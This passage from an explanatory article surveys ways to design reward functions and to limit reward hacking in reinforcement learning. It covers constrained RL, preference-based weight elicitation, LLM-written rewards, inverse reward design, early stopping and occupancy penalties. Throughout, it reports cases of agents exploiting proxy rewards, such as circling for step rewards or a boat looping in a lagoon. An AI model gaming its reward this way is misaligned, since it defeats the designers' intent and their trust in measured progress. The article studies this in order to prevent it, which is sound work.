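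A common repair is to adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Someone must set the strength, or gain, of each response. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied one gain in a simulated pushing task and found violation rates between 51% and 99.8%. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept the constrained quantities fairly steady near their limits. BRUCE's tolerance of different step sizes may therefore not carry over to other robots.

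Rare costs are even harder to handle. If a car crashes once per 100,000 km, most updates will include no crash. The multiplier drifts down after each of those updates, then jumps when a crash occurs.

The constraint also applies to an average. Suppose the hospital wants as many meals as possible for ward A, with at least 4 a day for ward B. A robot that serves only ward A on 60% of days and only ward B on the rest averages 6 meals a day for ward A and 4 for ward B. Under the constraint, this policy is better than delivering 4 meals to each ward every day, even though ward B gets nothing on most days. The multiplier cannot make the robot serve both wards every day either, because no weighted sum selects that policy.

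Finally, a limit covers only what the sensors record. In the cleaning task, Osei had to identify each way of cheating before the cost term could discourage it.

### Working out the terms and weights from questions

Shi and Knox propose a three-step procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It turns a description of the task into a weighted sum.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer keeps asking until the answers are ends in themselves, then finds at least one measurable outcome for each. Shi and Knox suggest adding different measures when an agent could game one, so that satisfying all of them at once requires roughly the right behaviour.

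This usually produces too many outcomes, some of which cause others. The designer therefore draws a graph of causes and gives every outcome a cost, such as the expense of measuring it. An outcome is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The designer aims to cover everything that matters at the lowest total cost. In an invented example, a hospital cares about spilled and late meals.

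| Outcome | Cost | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled meals | 6 | speed, sharp turns |
| Late meals | 2 | speed, kitchen delays |
| Speed | 1 | none |
| Sharp turns | 2 | none |
| Kitchen delays | 4 | none |

Measuring spilled and late meals directly costs 8. The cheapest cover, which measures speed, sharp turns and late meals, costs 5. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to finding the cheapest set of cuts that separates one side of a network from the other. Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly, even for large networks.

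The set of terms that is easier to measure does not always make the better reward. A robot penalised for speed instead of spills has a reason to drive slowly even when its tray is empty. The first of the eight checks on driving rewards is meant to catch this fault. If loose lids also cause spills but are missing from the graph, the reward will not penalise those spills. The chosen terms can also overlap, as speed and lateness do here, although the method is partly meant to reduce redundancy.

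The last step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. If the person prefers a trip with outcomes x₁ to one with outcomes x₂, the weights w must satisfy

w · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0

Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the algorithm picks questions that rule out about half of what remains. Suppose the hospital thinks one spilled meal is as bad as a delay of between 0 and 16 minutes. The first question is whether a spill is worse than an 8-minute delay. If it is, the next question asks about a 12-minute delay, and after four questions the range is one minute wide. For a reward with n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting range and ε is the error the designer will accept.

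The answers can't contradict each other, because the algorithm never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled. But this also makes mistakes permanent. If a spill is really as bad as a 3-minute delay and the person gets the first question wrong, truthful answers to the rest will lead to a range of 8 to 9 minutes. Some invented trips may also be so unlike real ones that people find them hard to judge.

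Shi and Knox give proofs and examples but no experiments. They did not train any agents on the resulting rewards or test whether non-experts can reliably draw the graph or answer the questions.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward and revise it by trial and error. The approach goes back to *Eureka* (2023), the system that generated eight rewards at a time for the button-pressing arm. Its rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 tasks in a second set. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the model was not just reproducing familiar formulas. When the model received only the task score, without the training record of each reward term, performance on the first set fell by 28.6% on average.

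A person has to supply that task score, which is the F of the earlier formula. The system can find a reward that leads to a high F, but it cannot tell whether F measures the right thing. Picking the best of many rewards by their F scores also optimises F, so a fault in F can grow in the same way as a fault in a reward.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treated reward writing as debugging. In their main tests, the model Claude Haiku wrote a reward, an agent trained on it for 500 episodes, and a program checked for signs of trouble:

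- The reward may be open to hacking if its average exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds in less than 20% of episodes.
- The added guidance may be too weak if the average is below 0.1 and the agent succeeds in less than 10% of episodes.
- Learning may have stalled if success improves by less than 5% over a trial of more than 1,000 episodes.

The language model received the results and revised its code up to three times before a final run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows success rates in the last 100 episodes on four grid worlds, averaged over ten runs. DoorKey is a version of the key-and-door task in which Metoyer's agents kept picking up the key.

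| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the first two tasks, an agent without guidance rarely succeeds, and the revised rewards helped a lot. In the other two, every added reward made the agent worse. One faulty DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The rewards were not required to be potential-based, which would have made circling worthless.

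Much of the improvement came from general advice rather than the diagnosis. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Success recovered to 87.6% and 70.7% when the model also received a fixed list of common mistakes, still without a diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt had the same list and a full description of the software. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5's first rewards already led to 91.1% success on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and its revised ones led to 99.9% on both. Diagnosis may therefore help less when the prompt or model is better. Writing two rewards,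 keeping the better one and revising it twice without any diagnosis gave higher average success rates than the diagnostic method on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Cut-offs that judge the cut-offs

The diagnostic rules are themselves threshold flags, with limits that someone chose. When the first rule's reward cut-off was lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, success rose from 53% to 74% on KeyCorridor but fell from 94% to 80% on DoorKey.

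These figures are hard to interpret because each setting had at most five runs. The third rule could never apply, since it needs more than 1,000 episodes and the trials had 500. Yet success on KeyCorridor varied by chance from 53% to 100% across different cut-offs for that rule. Most of the other apparent effects are smaller than this.

Simulated running and hopping robots provide clearer evidence of a bad cut-off. These tasks don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero. Because average rewards were still around 2,000, the first rule reported possible hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of its reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped rising. This ended the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance. The hopping robot improved far more with longer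 training on its original reward.

### Testing a reward before and during training

A separate record of success revealed the flaw in the DoorKey reward, which the agent could earn by walking in circles. Judged by reward alone, training would have appeared to be going well. Designers can keep such a record for any task with a measurable outcome, such as the proportion of meals delivered or the watts a walking robot uses. If they also use that measure to choose between many rewards, as Eureka does with F, they need a different measure for the final test.

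A designer can find some faults before training by checking whether the formula ranks pairs of behaviours as people do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. Six of the practitioners saw it while they adjusted Lunar Lander's reward weights.

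The first reward in the table below comes from the paper, and the second is an invented correction.

| Behaviour | Return if a crash gives −50 | Return if a crash gives −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 10 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive on 90% of trips and crash on 10% | 4 | −1 |
| Crash | −50 | −100 |

Suppose a person ranks the behaviours in the order shown. The first reward ranks the car that crashes on 10% of trips above the parked one, so it matches the person's ranking on five of the six pairs and scores 0.67. The second matches on all six and scores 1.

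The designer can compute the score without a true reward, and potential-based shaping does not change it if all the behaviours start from the same distribution of situations. But the score counts every pair equally, so 0.67 doesn't show that the one wrong pair is the most dangerous. Even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the reward is right. The second reward still ranks a car that crashes on 5% of trips, with an expected return of 4.5, above a parked one, and the designer would notice only by including that pair. Similarly, comparing pairs of ordinary boat races would not have revealed the problem with the lagoon.

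In a study with 11 practitioners, who chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty, access to the score raised the rate at which they picked one that trained well by 41%. Writing weights from scratch was still slow work in the Lunar Lander study, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit a reward to people's choices by maximising a smooth version of the score, the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

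Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two behaviours, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds to differences in return. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, one wrong answer has only a limited effect, whereas in Shi and Knox's procedure it can permanently exclude the right weights. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, mistakes do not change the best reward if people are wrong less than half the time on every pair. On three standard control tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those from the usual method of fitting preferences.

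### Someone still has to define success

All of these methods depend on a person's judgment of what counts as success. A limit in joules or a choice between two trips is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.03, and other people can check it. But the methods cannot correct a judgment that leaves something out. In the Lunar Lander study, participants tried to match the preferences of an expert, one of the paper's authors, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. If that expert had ignored fuel, a reward that led the lander to waste it could still have received a perfect score.

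## Learning cautiously from a reward known to be imperfect

A designer who suspects that a reward is wrong, but doesn't know where, can keep it and limit how much the agent relies on it. For instance, the agent might avoid situations that the designer never considered, or stay close to behaviour that people already accept. Every such method must assume something about how the written reward relates to the true one.

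### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the weights a designer writes down as evidence about the weights the designer wants. Designers usually check that the reward leads to good behaviour in the particular environments they have in mind, so the written weights reveal a lot about what matters in those environments but little about what matters elsewhere.

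In the Lavaland example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, preferably on dirt. She doesn't expect any lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the training environment M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ(w̃))

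Here w̃ stands for the written weights and w for the true ones. φ(w̃) lists the feature totals that a robot following the written reward would collect in M, so w · φ(w̃) is that robot's true return. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, meaning how plausible the weights were beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ(w′)) over every reward w′ that Alice could have written.

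Suppose that on the training map the robot can reach its target in ten steps on dirt or four on grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 per step on dirt and −3 on grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −10 instead of −12. The table lists four possible sets of true weights, all with −1 for dirt and equally likely beforehand. It is calculated with β equal to 1 and on the assumption that half the rewards Alice could have written lead to each route.

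| True weight on grass | True weight on lava | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance that Alice writes a reward favouring dirt | Probability given her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −10 | −12 | 88% | 49.9% |
| −3 | +3 | −10 | −12 | 88% | 49.9% |
| −1 | −5 | −10 | −4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| −1 | +3 | −10 | −4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The robot is now almost certain about grass's true weight but has learned nothing about lava's. The training map has no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well there whatever lava's true weight was.

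On larger problems, Z(w) is too hard to compute exactly, because it requires finding the best behaviour for every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a sample of possible rewards or by applying a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces on the training map.

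### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that lava's reward weight is uncertain doesn't by itself keep the robot off the lava. Suppose a new map has a short route, with three steps on dirt and two on lava, and a detour of nine steps on dirt.

| Route | Return if lava is −5 | Return if lava is +3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −13 | 3 | −5 | −13 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

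A robot that maximises its average return over the possible weights crosses the lava, because averaging the returns has the same effect as using lava's average weight. That average is −1 here, so the robot treats lava like dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case return across the sample, which leads it to take the detour.

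Worst-case planning, unlike averaging, depends on what counts as zero. If the robot measures every return relative to the lava route, that route always scores 0, while the detour scores +4 or −12. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot drives into the lava. If it measures returns relative to the detour, it takes the detour again. Of three reference points that the researchers tried in preliminary tests, the average features from the training map worked best. This reference point makes familiar behaviour the default. Taking the worst case separately for each step, which is more cautious than taking it for the whole route, also helped.

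The main experiments used training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps on which 5% of the cells were lava. Cautious robots were less likely to enter lava at all than robots that took the reward literally. In one version, two sets of sensors gave matching readings for every cell on the training map, but one set read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A reward based on either set would have worked in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sets identified as one.

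In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. It received 50 numbers describing each cell, and the designer's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

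Because of this caution, the robot also avoids good things it has not seen before. If the true weight on lava is +3, the robot scores 12 points less by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

The method suits a common kind of mistake, since many experts' rewards for Hungry Thirsty worked only in the easy layouts. But someone has to tell the robot which environments the designer had in mind, and the set of possible rewards must include one close to the truth. If the features were the colour values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The experiments involved no human designers, and the model does not account for systematic errors, such as a habit of judging states one at a time.

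### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues instead limit how long the agent trains. They assume that the designer can put an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, in the geometric picture that explains why the true reward can fall. Training stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ × sin θ

The distance is between the occupancy measures of the policies before and after the step, and ‖R‖ is the length of the part of the proxy that affects how it ranks policies.

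The left side divided by ‖R‖ is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The true reward falls if its direction is more than 90 degrees from the step. If the true reward's direction can be up to 30 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward can fall once the step is more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, where the cosine is below sin 30°, or 0.5.

For the hospital robot whose proxy overvalued ward A's meals, the angle is just under 30 degrees and ‖R‖ is 3.61. The proxy increases by 3.61 per unit of distance until the robot reaches its limit of ten meals, and by 0.71 per unit after that.

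| Bound the designer chooses | Lowest acceptable gain | When training stops | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.63 | when the proxy is at its maximum | 10.0 |
| 30 degrees | 1.80 | at the limit of ten meals | 14.2 |

The 30-degree bound keeps the true reward from falling from 14.2 to 10, but the 10-degree bound is wrong and gives no protection. Even with the correct bound, the robot earns much less than the best possible true reward of 20, which it would get by delivering all ten meals to ward B.

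If the bound is correct, the true reward is guaranteed never to fall during training. Because the proxy's gains never speed up along the steepest path, once one step fails, every later step would fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping point is therefore the best on the path for the least favourable true reward within the bound. They also give a penalised version of the proxy for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the path.

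A pessimistic rule often stops too soon. For example, if only ward A's meals had true value, the angle would be about 34 degrees, and a correct bound of 35 degrees would stop the robot at a true reward of 5.8 instead of 10.

In the simulated worlds where Karwowski and colleagues had measured drops in true reward, early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. The loss was smallest in the randomly generated worlds, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, and largest in the grids with a cliff.

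Karwowski and colleagues also estimated when early stopping gains more than it loses. Among the runs with a drop, a fitted line puts the break-even point at a drop of about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, but most drops in these worlds were far smaller than that. Early stopping therefore usually gives up more than it saves, and they recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

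### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* starts from a base policy, which is behaviour that people already accept. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, average speed is correlated with short commutes until cars block a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

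This definition leads to a guarantee. Let p be a new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and t its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

t ≥ (p − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. With both scaled to add up to 1,

χ² = Σ η_new(s, a)² / η_base(s, a) − 1

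To see where the guarantee comes from, rescale both rewards so that they average 0 under the base policy, with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

The error is uncorrelated with the true reward and averages 0 under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average error by visiting different states, but only to √χ² at most, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So p is at most r × t + √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the bound on t.

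Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time in a certain group of states. A new policy spends more time in those states but otherwise divides its time in the same proportions. The table shows how much proxy reward the new policy must gain to guarantee that it beats the base policy.

| Time the new policy spends there | √χ² | Proxy gain needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
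| 2% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 4.92 | 2.95 |

If the base policy never visits a state, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does, and the guarantee disappears.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Developers who train language models on human feedback already keep the new policy close to a base policy by comparing the probabilities the two assign to actions. This can fail when actions have lasting effects. Suppose that at each step the base policy enters a dead end with probability 0.01%, and the new policy does so with probability 1%. These probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but after 500 steps the base policy is stuck in about 5% of runs and the new one in more than 99%.

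In the insulin simulation, too, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step can leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* includes a proof that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of closeness are equivalent, because the response is the only action.

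The type of divergence matters too. Language-model training usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If the new policy is 10,000 times as likely to reach a state, the logarithm is only 9.2. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

In practice, the researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate the divergence. They subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward. They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, on the tomato-watering task, and on a chatbot. For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and both penalty columns use chi-squared penalties.

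| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | same method | not tested |

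Policies trained on the proxy alone always did much worse than the base policy, while those trained with the occupancy penalty always did better. The penalty closed most of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the insulin task, but little of it in the epidemic task, perhaps because much better policies there would have to behave very differently from the base policy. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty slightly outperformed the usual KL penalty, which scored 16.8.

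The formula also suggests a penalty strength, but the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this way, so the table shows what the method can achieve more than what it usually would.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the least favourable true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same notation, a policy's gain under that reward is

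worst t = r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

This is the exact worst case over the states that the base policy visits, while the earlier formula is only a lower bound. Both formulas equal zero when p = √(1 − r²) × √χ², so they agree on which policies are certain to beat the base policy. But they can rank the other policies differently, and so lead training to different policies.

The table compares the two methods. The worst-case scores are scaled so that the base policy scores 0, and they exclude states the base policy never visits.

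| Task | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, new method | True reward, base policy | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot | −1.84 | −0.10 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

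The new method had a better worst case on every task, and a far better one on two. Measured by the true rewards, it did better on two tasks and worse on three. Some of the worst-case gain came from training the second network for longer. When Liu and colleagues gave the older method the same extra training, its worst case improved to −13,500 on the traffic task and to −1.1 on the tomato task, where it beat the new method.

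The comparison favours the new method, because it optimises the worst-case score and the researchers chose its correlation setting by that score. The enormous negative numbers also come from implausible rewards, which can put extreme penalties on states the base policy rarely visits.

All the worst-case scores in the table are negative, so none of these policies is certain to beat the base policy. Copying the base policy would score 0, so training also did not find the policy with the best worst-case score.

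A second version of the method did obtain a positive score by assuming more, namely that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with no negative weights, so only the weights are uncertain. Under the worst such sum, it scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for the occupancy penalty. The guarantee covers errors in the weights but doesn't apply when terms are missing. When the researchers tested the method on sums of the terms in the true reward, which include commuting time and political cost, its worst-case scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

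The worst-case weights can also help a designer revise the reward. For the traffic policy that the first version produced, nearly all the weight fell on the distance between cars, so that is the term to examine first.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to pay less attention to a reward when estimates of it disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

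score = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

Here μ is the average value that five learned estimators assign to the action, and σ_m is how much they disagree. σ_h is the disagreement between three simulated human judges. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5. If an action has an average value of 8 and both disagreements are 1, its score is 2.7, so the agent prefers an action with an average value of 4 and no disagreement.

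When values are negative, the formula raises the score of uncertain actions. An action worth −8 with the same disagreement scores −2.7, which is better than an action worth −4 with no disagreement. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume positive values. In a task whose rewards are mostly costs, such as energy or time, the agent could favour actions because they are uncertain. As with worst-case planning, the result depends on where zero is set on the reward scale.

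In the main test, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid in which the goal gave a reward of 10 and three traps gave a false reward of 4. In the last 100 episodes, the method made 274.0 trap visits, compared with 4,289.5 for a standard algorithm, a reduction of 93.6%. Three other methods, designed to make learning more conservative or stable, did not reduce trap visits.

Avoiding traps did not necessarily mean doing the task well. On a small grid, Singha reports a true return of −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning. Each step lowers the return by 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so an agent would get −4.0 by wandering for a full episode without reaching the goal. The observed return of 9.1, however, suggests the agent did reach it. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but they differ by 13.1, so it is unclear how well the agent did.

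The simulated judges' disagreement also made the traps easy to detect, because one judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere. Without the judges, the method still reduced trap visits on the small grid from 16.2 to 4, which is better evidence that it can work. When the method estimated uncertainty but didn't use it to discount rewards, there were still 13.5 trap visits.

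Singha also ran tests on simulated walking robots. On one, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while the new method stayed near 110, close to the average of a reference policy trained to move smoothly. Singha takes the lower return as a sign that the robot avoided exploiting the simulator, but it could also mean that the robot had learned less.

### Would any of this have stopped the boat?

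Nobody has tested these methods on the boat that circled in a lagoon, but their assumptions suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on choosing the right assumption.

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If the boat's designers had specified its training course as that environment, the method would have treated circling as evidence of what they wanted. It could help only if they had in mind a course without the lagoon. Discounting by uncertainty would probably not help either. The game awards points for targets consistently, so after enough laps the estimators would all give similar, high values for circling, even though the designers didn't want it.

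Early stopping would work if the designers had chosen a large enough angle. But they believed the score reflected racing, so they would probably have chosen a small one. The occupancy penalty looks more promising, because human players try to finish the race and a policy that stayed in the lagoon would differ greatly from theirs. But the designers would need recordings of human play, and the penalty would also discourage a better racing style that no human uses. A task that nobody can yet do may have no suitable base policy.

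A designer who has a base policy still needs to know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. The designer could estimate this by having experts judge the true reward in a sample of situations. If they judged 100 independent moments of driving and the sample correlation was 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

That may be too imprecise for the worst-case method. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues trained policies with this method using correlations from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a higher true reward than the base policy. On the tomato task, correlations from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the base policy's 5.96, while the others scored at most 1.02. The method weights the penalty relative to the proxy by √(1 − r²)/r, where r is the correlation, and this weight more than halves as r rises from 0.34 to 0.63.

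The original occupancy penalty uses √(1 − r²) instead, which falls only from 0.94 to 0.78 over the same range. This makes it less sensitive to a poor estimate of the correlation, but it can still be wrong across the whole range. On the tomato task, every strength the formula gives for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 led to a true reward below 1. The version that scored 9.1 used a strength researchers had found by checking the true reward.
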